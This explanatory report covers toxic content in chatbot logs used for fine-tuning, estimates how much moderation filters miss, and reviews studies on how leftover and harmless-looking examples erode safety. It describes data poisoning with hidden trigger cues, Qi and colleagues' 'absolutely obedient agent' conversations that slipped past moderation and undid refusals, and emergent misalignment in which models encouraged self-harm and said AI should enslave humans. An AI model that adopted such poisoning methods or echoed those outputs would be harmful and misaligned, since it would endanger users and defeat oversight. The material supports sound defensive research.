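Zhao and colleagues ran two tools on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI Moderation flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool missed a good deal that the other caught.

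Yan and colleagues used the same two tools on ShareChat, with the same Detoxify threshold of 0.1. The table compares the share of turns flagged:

| Collection | Tool | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WildChat** | Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| **WildChat** | OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** (sample) | OpenAI Moderation | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| **ShareChat** | Detoxify | 4.1% | 1.6% |
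| **ShareChat** | OpenAI Moderation | 2.9% | 3.2% |

The LMSYS-Chat-1M figures come from a sample of 1,000 that Zhao and colleagues checked. Yan and colleagues ran Detoxify only on turns in languages it supports, so the Detoxify rates for ShareChat exclude turns in other languages.

In both WildChat and ShareChat, Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's tool did, but fewer chatbot turns. This may be because users swear more than chatbots do, while OpenAI's tool also flags politely written replies about violence or self-harm. If so, a developer who relied on Detoxify alone might remove rude requests and keep harmful answers.

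The rates also vary by chatbot. In ShareChat, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 1.8% of Perplexity's. On all five platforms, conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic replies. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update. Older logs may therefore need stricter filtering than newer ones from the same service.

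The *sharetrawl* maintainers applied four methods to individual messages in their September 2026 release, but the methods did not cover the same messages:

| Method | Messages flagged | Share of messages covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Detoxify** (threshold 0.5) | 1.69% | 79.9% |
| **OpenAI Moderation** | 2.79% | 57.4% |
| **Two-stage model judge** | 2.98% | 98.7% |
| **Llama Guard 3 1B** (threshold 0.9) | 4.80% | 79.9% |

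OpenAI's tool was still processing the files in order, so the messages it had covered were not a random sample. Its rate could change considerably once it reaches the remaining platforms. The Detoxify rate is not comparable with those for WildChat and ShareChat because it was measured with a threshold five times as high.

### Two estimates of what remains

The ToxicChat results allow a rough, illustrative calculation, not taken from the papers, of what a filter leaves behind. Suppose a developer has a million prompts, of which 71,000 (7.1%) are toxic. A filter with OpenAI Moderation's recall of 11.7% would remove about 8,300 of the toxic prompts. At a precision of 84.3%, it would also remove about 1,500 harmless ones. About 990,100 prompts would remain, of which 62,700 (6.3%) would be toxic.

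The same calculation for two other filters gives:

| Filter | Toxic prompts removed | Harmless prompts removed | Toxic prompts left | Toxic share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Moderation** (2023) | 8,300 | 1,500 | 62,700 | 6.3% |
| **RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat** (2023) | 48,800 | 15,500 | 22,200 | 2.4% |
| **ARBITER** (2026) | 62,400 | 48,100 | 8,600 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that each filter has the same recall and precision on the new prompts as in the test. Lower recall would raise the toxic share, while lower precision would hardly affect it.

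WildChat has no human labels for such a calculation, but the overlap between its two tools provides another way to estimate the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Here, Detoxify flagged 3.73/6.05, or about 62%, of the user turns that OpenAI's tool had flagged. If Detoxify also catches 62% of all toxic turns, the 8.12% that it flagged implies a total of

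$$
\frac{8.12\times 6.05}{3.73}\approx 13.2\%
$$

If a developer removed every user turn that either tool flagged (10.46% of user turns), toxic turns amounting to 2.7% of the original data would remain. They would make up about 3% (2.7/89.5) of the smaller dataset. This calculation is also illustrative and was not made by Zhao and colleagues.

The estimate assumes that the tools miss toxic turns independently, so that one is no more likely to miss a turn because the other did. This is doubtful because both can miss the same polite requests. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of safety monitors missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. Shared misses make the estimate too low. If another 2% of WildChat's user turns were toxic in ways that neither tool could detect, the toxic share left after filtering would be about 5.3% instead of 3%. The estimate would be too high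 if the tools specialized in different kinds of toxicity, because they would then flag few of the same turns.

The calculation also assumes that every flag is correct. False alarms from a single tool increase that tool's count without increasing the overlap, which makes the estimate too high. If a quarter of the turns flagged by only one tool were harmless, the remaining toxic share would fall from 3% to about 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues say that most of the single-tool flags they checked were correct, but they give no percentage.

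OpenAI's tool had a recall of 11.7% in ToxicChat but, if the assumptions hold, about 46% in WildChat. If the ToxicChat recall and precision applied to WildChat, about 44% of WildChat's user turns would have to be toxic, which is implausible. A likely reason for the difference is that sexual content made up 88.51% of the user turns that the tool flagged in WildChat, and explicit text is relatively easy to recognize. The studies may also have used different versions of the tool. A developer therefore cannot assume that recall measured on one dataset applies to another.

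Even a small percentage can mean many examples. If 3% of the 302,406 WildChat prompts used for Olmo 3 were toxic, that would be about 9,000 prompts. Some of the replies to them would be good refusals, so the number of harmful replies could be much lower.

### Auditing a filtered dataset

The most direct way to measure what remains is to read a random sample of the conversations the filter kept. If $k$ out of $n$ sampled conversations are toxic, $k/n$ estimates the toxic share of the filtered dataset. Reading a sample of the removed conversations reveals the filter's false alarms but not its misses.

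A sample with no toxic conversations does not prove that the dataset is clean. If a share $q$ of the dataset is toxic, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is

$$
(1-q)^n
$$

If a fraction $q$ of conversations is toxic, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains no toxic ones is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. A developer who reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing toxic can therefore be 95% confident that the toxic share is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean conversations.

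In *sharetrawl*, Claude Opus checked 2,000 rejected conversations and found one miss, a rate of 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.28%). At that rate, the full set of 151,783 rejected conversations would contain about 76 misses, or 429 at the upper bound of the interval. The two stages together had flagged 14,998 conversations, so the first stage passed about 99.5% of those Opus would have flagged to the second stage, and probably at least 97%.

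Those figures measure only agreement with Opus, and the maintainers warn that their labels are model judgements, not the truth. People should therefore read at least part of such a sample.

A developer can make better use of readers' time by sampling more heavily where the filter is likely to miss toxic content, such as just below its threshold. The developer then needs to weight the results by group size. Suppose a filter keeps 900,000 conversations, of which 50,000 scored just below the threshold and 850,000 scored much lower. Readers check 500 from each group and find 50 toxic conversations in the first and five in the second. The estimated totals are 5,000 and 8,500, so about 1.5% of the filtered dataset is toxic. Without weighting, the estimate would be 5.5% (55 out of 1,000). Most of the toxic conversations are in the low-scoring group, even though its rate is only 1%, so an audit of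 only borderline cases would miss them.

Human readers make mistakes too. In ToxicChat's trial round, the four researchers agreed on 96.11% of 720 messages. They disagreed on nearly 4%, which is a large share when only 7.22% were toxic. If little toxic material remains, a few labelling errors can substantially change the estimate of how much there is. Lin and colleagues had two people read each message they labelled, discussed every disagreement, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had marked as harmless.

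For instruction-tuning data, the readers should judge the request and the reply separately, so that a good refusal does not count as a miss.

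## What leftover harmful examples do to a fine-tuned model

An audit can estimate how many harmful examples a filter missed, but not how much they will change the model. Researchers measure that effect by mixing a known number of harmful examples into clean training data, training a model on the mixture and counting how many harmful test questions it answers. A few hundred harmful examples among tens of thousands can undo much of a model's earlier safety training, although the effect varies widely between models and datasets.

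### How one harmful reply affects other requests

Training on a harmful reply makes that reply more probable. It also changes the answers to other requests, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose training takes one small step on a request $x$ with the reply $r$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another reply $r'$, to a different request $x'$, changes by

$$
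\Delta\log p(r'\mid x')\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla\log p(r'\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log p(r\mid x)
$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and each $\nabla$ lists how the log-probability would change with each weight. If the same weight changes would favour both replies, the product is positive and the second reply becomes more probable too. Advice on forging a signature and advice on stalking share little content, but both comply with a request the model could have refused. Training on the first can therefore make the second more likely, even if the data contain nothing about stalking.

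Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, found signs of such a shared tendency inside five chat models. They averaged the numbers that one layer of each model computed for harmful prompts, and did the same for harmless prompts. They then shifted the numbers for harmful test questions away from the harmful average and towards the harmless one. Without any training, this raised the share of questions that Llama 2 7B answered harmfully from zero to 72.6%. Fine-tuning also moved the harmful average. In Llama 2 7B, its cosine similarity to the original was only 0.58 (1 would mean no change in direction).

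*DataShield* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmless data could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but had become more likely to comply in general. If leftover harmful examples have the same effect, a fine-tuned model may detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

### Base models and models that already refuse

A base model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes one that complied with a request for a story portraying people with a genetic mutation as inferior. Internal features that respond to harmful content were active, but the model had not yet learned to connect such content with refusal.

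Instruction tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests if the data contain enough good refusals, but harmful replies in the data teach it to comply. A filter that deletes good refusals along with harmful requests can therefore make the model more likely to comply.

A chat model with safety training already refuses most harmful requests, so harmful examples weaken its existing tendency to refuse. Most of the experiments below start from such a model, as a company does when it retrains its chatbot on last month's conversations. Their results apply less directly to a developer who starts from a base model.

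### An experiment with known doses

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five models that already refused most harmful requests: Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). They used five tasks:

- **SQL:** turning a question into a database query.
- **NL2BASH:** turning a description into a computer command.
- **SAMSum:** summarizing messenger chats.
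- **CHEAT:** telling human-written abstracts from ones that an AI has polished.
- **TOXIC:** recognizing toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset.

The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. After removing near-duplicates, the team set aside 1,500 harmful question-answer pairs. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each task with 0, 100, 500 or 1,500 of these pairs mixed in. To measure the harmful rate, they asked each trained model 700 other harmful questions from BeaverTails and had a separate model judge the answers.

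They also wanted to know how much filtering would help, so they ran five moderation tools on the 1,500 harmful questions:

| Tool | Questions caught | Questions missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Moderation** | 602 | 898 | 40% |
| **ShieldGemma** | 771 | 729 | 51% |
| **Llama Guard 2** | 860 | 640 | 57% |
| **WildGuard** | 1,075 | 425 | 72% |
| **GPT-4o** | 1,108 | 392 | 74% |

The team then trained the models on each task with only the 392 pairs that GPT-4o had missed. The harmful rates for the SQL task were:

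| Model | No harmful pairs | 100 pairs | 500 pairs | 1,500 pairs | 392 leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2B** | 4.5% | 51.1% | 63.8% | 62.0% | 46.6% |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 0% | 2.2% | 53.1% | 59.5% | 27.6% |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 0% | 2.7% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 27.9% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 13.7% | 45.4% | 50.5% | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| **Qwen 7B** | 3.1% | 48.7% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 43.3% |

The 392 leftover harmful examples made up only about 0.5% of the SQL training data, yet they raised Llama 2 7B's harmful rate from 0% to 27.6%. Without filtering, the rate would have been 59.5%, so the best filtering tool prevented about half of the increase for Llama 2 7B, but very little of it for Mistral 7B.

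Filtering helped so little in some models because the damage levels off as the number of harmful pairs grows. Gemma 2B answered 51.1% of the test questions harmfully after training on only 100 pairs, and 62.0% after training on 1,500. A filter would need a recall above 93% to leave fewer than 100 of the 1,500 pairs. If the remaining pairs resembled a random sample, Gemma 2B might still answer about half of the questions harmfully. The two Llama models were far less affected by 100 pairs, but not by 500.

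The harmful pairs left after filtering seem to have been milder than average. In the SQL data, they damaged Gemma 2B and Qwen 7B slightly less than 100 randomly chosen ones did. A moderation tool tends to catch the most blatant examples, and some of the questions it missed may have been harmless but mislabeled. Removing 74% of the pairs may therefore have removed more than 74% of the harmful material, but the remainder was still enough to weaken every model.

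Performance on the SQL task alone would not have revealed the problem. Llama 2 7B wrote 78.9% of the database queries correctly after training on clean data and 80.0% after training with all 1,500 harmful pairs. On TOXIC, however, the model's F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.58, so it became worse at recognizing toxic prompts as well as more willing to answer harmful ones.

The damage also extended to other questions. After training on SQL with all 1,500 pairs, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 94.5% of the questions in HEx-PHI and 96.0% of those in CatQA, two test sets based on uses that AI companies prohibit. Before fine-tuning, it had answered none of them harmfully. Many of these questions cover the same broad subjects as the training pairs, so the result is better evidence that the damage spreads to new questions than that it spreads to new kinds of harm.

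### Why the share of harmful data is a poor guide

The same 392 leftovers had very different effects in different tasks. For Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Task | Leftovers' share of the training data | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | 0.5% | 27.6% |
| **CHEAT** | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| **NL2BASH** | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| **SAMSum** | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| **TOXIC** | 7.2% | 12.4% |

Leftover harmful examples made up five times as large a share of the SAMSum data as of the SQL data, but the harmful rate after training on SAMSum was less than a sixth as high. The pattern was the same when the number of harmful pairs rose to 500. These made up 3.3% of the SAMSum data and produced a harmful rate of 6.6%, while in SQL they made up 0.6% and produced 53.1%.

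Training length may explain part of the difference. The team used batches of 96 examples, so one pass through the SQL data took about 810 steps, and one through SAMSum took about 160. But training on TOXIC took fewer than 60 steps and still led to a higher harmful rate than training on SAMSum, so the content of the task probably matters too.

Adding clean data can reduce the effect of harmful data, but much more for some models than for others. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only 100 harmful pairs, its harmful rate rose to 33.1%. With clean SQL data added, the rate was only 2.2%. For Gemma 2B, the two rates were 52.9% and 51.1%, so the clean data made almost no difference.

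*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports tests on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which a hidden cue in the request always accompanied the harmful replies. The number of harmful examples largely determined whether the models learned to comply when the cue was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Clean examples without the cue may do little to correct what the model has learned about it. Harmful examples left after filtering may not contain such a cue, so this result does not show how many can safely remain.

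The effect of the roughly 9,000 toxic WildChat prompts in the earlier illustration for Olmo 3 is therefore hard to predict. If one in ten had a harmful reply, the instruction-tuning dataset would contain about 900 such replies. That is more than twice as many harmful examples as were left over in Yang and colleagues' study, but only 0.04% of the dataset. The developer would have to train a model and test it to find out the effect.

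### When clean data makes harmful data stronger

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of the leftover examples instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this with bird names in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained a small model to answer a user called Michael with bird names that have fallen out of use since the nineteenth century. This alone had little effect on its answers to other questions. They then added examples in which other users received bird names still in use today. After that, the model answered Michael like someone from the nineteenth century 72% of the time, up from 8%, but rarely answered anyone else that way.

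If every training example contains both a question about birds and the name Michael, the model cannot learn which of the two goes with the old-fashioned answers. Clean examples, in which other users ask similar questions and get modern answers, link the old-fashioned answers to the name. The effect therefore depends on a feature that appears in the bad examples but not in the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names in a related experiment, the effect disappeared. Clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the bad data, and unrelated instructions had little or no effect in most of the tests.

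The team found the same pattern with some harmful behaviour. Harmful examples left in chat logs could share an identifying feature by accident, for example if many came from users who opened their role-plays with the same text. The experiments did not test this, and they used two small language models, an image classifier and data the researchers had constructed. Still, the results are a reason for developers not to judge a suspicious batch by training on it alone, since it may have little effect until it is mixed with the rest of the data.

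### Offensive replies

BeaverTails mostly tests whether a model will answer harmful questions. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) instead studied abusive language and other replies that could distress a user. The researchers mixed 12,000 offensive exchanges into 28,000 harmless ones. The offensive exchanges came partly from Reddit and partly from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, so they were closer to real chat logs than most test data is. However, the researchers chose the proportion of offensive exchanges themselves.

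A second dataset contained subtler problems, such as agreeing with a user's abuse, expressing a biased opinion or overlooking signs that a user might harm themselves. These made up 10% of 22,000 exchanges. The team trained Llama 2 7B's chat version on each dataset, before and after filtering, and measured how often it gave a toxic reply to a toxic message:

| Training data | Offensive replies | Subtler problems |
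|---|---|---|
| **Clean data only** | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| **Unfiltered mixture** | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| **Filtered with Llama 2 as judge** | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| **Filtered with Perspective** | 29.0% | 51.7% |
| **Filtered with OpenAI Moderation** | 38.0% | 53.0% |

None of the filters brought the model's rate of toxic replies close to the rate with clean data, and all of them worked less well on subtler problems. Perspective caught 19.65% of the replies that overlooked a user's distress, and OpenAI's tool caught 36.52%. The classifier that measured the results missed about 40% of toxic replies in its own test, so the true rates of toxic replies were probably higher.

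The fine-tuned models produced almost no toxic replies to harmless messages, so a developer who tested them only with such messages would have missed the change.

The study also included BART, a much smaller model without safety training. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered mixture raised its rate of offensive replies from 2.5% to 22.8%, a smaller increase than Llama 2's. With the data containing subtler problems, the rate rose from 10.0% to 79.8%, a larger increase than Llama 2's. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of safety training, but Llama 2's safety training did not protect it from either dataset.

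### Newer models and uncertain measurements

Yang and colleagues' main experiment used models from 2023 and early 2024, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 32B on all 1,500 harmful pairs. Harmful rates rose from 2.4–8.1% before fine-tuning to 50.6–62.1% afterwards, so these newer models were no more resistant than the older ones to a large number of harmful examples. This part of the study does not show how they would respond to the 392 leftovers.

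Older models remain common in this research. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) still used Llama 2 7B, with harmful pairs from BeaverTails. Larger current models, with more extensive safety training, could respond differently.

Yang and colleagues used BeaverTails' labels to choose the harmful pairs and a model to judge the answers, and both can be wrong. With 700 test questions, a rate of 27.6% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way from the choice of questions. That is far too small to explain the gap between SQL and SAMSum, but results could also vary between training runs.

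A single fine-tuned model can also give very different answers to the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a model that once refused a harmful request and scolded the user for it, but another time made racist remarks about international students. Small differences in the rate of harmful answers therefore mean little unless researchers repeat the tests.

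### Harmful examples that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately added the harmful examples in all of these experiments. Examples that a filter misses are harder to study because nobody knows in advance which ones they are. The closest evidence comes from preference training, where each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After preference training, the model complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers compared its internal activity for the old and new replies, then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies differed in a similar way. In the closest matches, the request was often crude or harmful, and the preferred reply complied while the rejected one refused. In one pair, the preferred reply was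 a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

To check whether these pairs had caused the change, Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 closest matches from the 378,000 training pairs and repeated the training. Harmful replies fell by 63%. Keeping the 30,000 pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected replies cut harmful replies by 78%, which suggests that many of the pairs had the wrong reply marked as better. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a model judge ranked highest for toxicity reduced harmful replies less, so the most toxic pairs did not necessarily do the most damage.

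In preference data, as in chat logs, it matters which model wrote the replies. Twenty language models generated the preference dataset, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced harmful replies by 84%.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in Dolci, the dataset Ai2 built for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's instruction data, and its score on safety tests fell after they trained it on the preference pairs. In one case, the model refused an unsafe request before preference training but largely complied afterwards, adding disclaimers.

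Goodfire's own account of the study, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that models of up to 70 billion parameters became less resistant to some harmful requests. The largest model used preference data from *Tulu 3* instead of Dolci. Goodfire sells software for this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding such problems. But Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, also reports that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests. It says Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs that favoured complying over refusing.

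These results show that harmful examples can remain in a carefully built dataset and weaken a model without anyone intending it. They do not show how much of the damage came from user conversations, which supplied only about 12% of the prompts in Olmo 3's preference data. Supervised fine-tuning might need more harmful examples to produce the same effect. It only makes the harmful reply more probable, while a mislabelled preference pair also trains the model away from the refusal.

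## Training examples that look harmless but weaken safety

Ordinary training examples, such as shopping lists and maths problems, can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. The model could therefore lose some of its safety training even if a content filter removed every harmful reply from the data. To address this, researchers have built filters that estimate how an example would change the model, whatever the example contains.

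### How ordinary data weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used instruction-tuning datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate counts only answers with a 5:

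| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| **Llama 2 7B** | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| **Llama 2 7B** | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training on openly harmful examples did more damage, but these increases came from a single pass through data that developers used every day. Qi and colleagues suggest that the increases may occur because the model forgets some of its earlier safety training, or because learning to be more helpful works against its tendency to refuse.

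Llama 2 also lost more of its safety training when the researchers used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta recommended. After the training, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently succeeded more often than others, so a developer who tested only one kind of request could miss the problem.

In the same study, the researchers designed ten harmless-looking conversations to weaken a model's safety training. In them, the chatbot called itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the conversations. After ten training passes through them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. The test requests used the same obedient-agent instructions, which had not produced harmful responses from the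 original model. People often ask chatbots to play obedient characters, so chat logs could accidentally contain milder versions of these conversations, but the researchers did not test real logs.

### A small share of the data can do most of the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the individual harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. They used keywords to remove openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the rest by their similarity to ten harmful examples. One ranking compared the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Another compared gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights.

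The team trained Llama 2 7B's chat version on the 100 highest-ranked examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. He and colleagues call the result an attack success rate, but the requests were plainly worded, so it is comparable to a harmful rate:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| **100 random examples** | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| **100 examples chosen by representation** | 71.0% | 31.8% |
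| **100 examples chosen by gradient** | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| **Whole dataset** | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples produced a rate of 65.8%. The worst Alpaca examples therefore did about as much damage as those.

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. To test whether the format mattered, the researchers rewrote the replies in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The harmful rate after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the topics had not changed. This is strong evidence that a filter cannot predict an example's effect from its topic alone.

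He et al. conjecture that training on lists can weaken safety because it changes how replies start. Refusals usually start with a few standard words, such as "I'm sorry, but". Training on lists makes the model more likely to start with "1." instead, and a reply that starts with the first step of a plan would probably continue with the second.

Maths data had a similar effect. Training on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems, raised the harmful rate from 0% to 41.0%. Training on the 100 problems least similar to harmful examples raised it to only 19.4%. However, this training also improved the model's accuracy on new maths problems less, from 18.4% to 19.2%, compared with 21.0% after training on the random problems. The harmful rate may have risen less simply because the model learned less.

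In these experiments, the model saw the same 100 examples five times with no others in between, whereas a normal instruction-tuning dataset would mix them with many thousands of others. The rates therefore show which examples are risky, but they do not predict the effect of those examples in a larger dataset.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on coding replies with security flaws that the users had not asked for. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, and that the effect was most noticeable in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

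The follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes models that encouraged users to harm themselves, made sexist remarks and said that AI should enslave humans. Before publication, Betley and colleagues surveyed experts, who had not expected this result.

Two control experiments help explain the broad misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not develop it, so training on code was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code did not develop it either when the conversation presented the code as educational. The misalignment therefore seems to come from training on examples of giving flawed code to someone who expects it to work, not from the flaws alone.

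In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why the behaviour spreads. They had to add a penalty to the training loss to get a model to misbehave only in the training domain. Without the penalty, general misbehaviour fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small changes in the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect in other ways, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

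Many people ask chatbots for code, and a toxicity classifier would not detect a security hole in the answer. A tool that checks code for vulnerabilities might, so these examples look harmless only to an ordinary content filter. The original experiment used 6,000 insecure examples and no secure ones, so it does not show that a few flawed programs in a large chat dataset would have the same effect. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) reports that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

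### Scoring an example by its effect

Training on even a harmless reply can make harmful replies more likely if the same weight changes make both more probable. A filter can therefore estimate this effect for an example $z$ from its gradient, written $g(z)$.

He and colleagues collected harmful replies to a few harmful requests and safe replies to the same requests. They averaged the gradients for each group to get $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$, then scored every training example as follows:

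$$
\text{score}(z)=\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle
$$

The angle brackets mean an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. A high score means training on the example would favour the harmful replies more than the safe ones.

Suppose the model had only two weights, with $g_{\text{harm}}=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The scores for three invented examples would be:

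| Example | Gradient | Product with $g_{\text{harm}}$ | Product with $g_{\text{safe}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List of party ideas** | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| **Summary of an article** | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| **Careful medical answer** | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.00 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The list and the summary are about equally similar to the harmful replies. But the summary would also make the safe replies more likely, so it is less risky. A filter that removed only one of the three examples would remove the list.

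Subtracting the second product made a large difference. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by similarity to harmful replies, the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to a higher harmful rate (53.1%) than the 100 highest-ranked ones (46.6%). With the full score, the rates were 3.8% for the lowest-ranked examples and 66.5% for the highest-ranked ones.

Real gradients have an entry for every weight, which can mean billions for each example. They are also noisy, and long replies make the comparison less reliable. He et al. used only the first ten tokens of each reply, which usually show whether the model will refuse. This shortcut would miss a reply that starts harmlessly and becomes a problem later.

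### Filters that use internal representations

Comparing internal representations takes less computation because the filter only runs each example through the model, without computing a gradient. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called LARF. It first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. The researchers increased or decreased the weights in one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that sounded harmful. In Llama 3 8B, the 13th layer had the greatest effect.

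LARF then records that layer's output for harmful answers and for refusals of the same requests. An example scores highly if the layer's output for it is closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for refusals. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rate of harmful responses rose from 3.5% to 39.0%, compared with 18.5% after training on random examples. After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, it was 0%.

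Removing high-scoring examples from a larger dataset had a much smaller effect. The researchers took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and maths, and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5 7B trained on code, this cut the harmful rate from 37.5% to 31.5%. With maths, the harmful rate fell by no more than 0.75 percentage points for any of the three models. Performance on the tasks themselves hardly changed.

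*DataShield* measures how far an example would push the model towards complying. The method subtracts the average representation of refusals from that of harmful answers, which gives a direction $v$ that stands for compliance. It then compares the reply in the dataset, $y'$, with the reply $y$ that the original model would have given:

$$
\text{shift}=\left(h(y')-h(y)\right)\cdot v
$$

Here $h$ is the average representation of a reply at one layer. The shift is large when the original model would have answered cautiously but the dataset's reply is eager. Generating a new reply for every example would take too long, so the researchers estimate $h(y)$ from the last token of the request.

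They tested the method on 10,000 examples from each dataset and removed the 20% with the largest shifts. The table gives harmful rates on DirectHarm4, a set of requests that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer:

| Model | Dataset | Before training | No filter | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
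| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 51.3% |

Both methods helped in every case, but only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca came close to its original safety. After training on filtered Dolly data, all three models still gave harmful answers to about half of the requests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, and recommend combining it with training methods that protect the model.

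Some of the "harmless" data in these studies is not entirely harmless. One of the Dolly examples that *DataShield* ranks as most damaging tells a child how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a lightbulb. A strict model judge could flag this example.

Llama Guard, a content filter, found some of the damaging examples in the Dolly dataset but did not reliably identify which of the others were safe to train on. *DataShield* ranked Dolly's examples by the probability Llama Guard gave that each was unsafe. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples ranked most unsafe raised the harmful rate on DirectHarm4 to 82.5%, slightly more than LARF's selection did. Training on the 1,000 ranked safest still produced a rate of 66.8%, compared with 2.0% for the examples that DataShield's own method ranked safest.

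### Filtering a full instruction-tuning dataset

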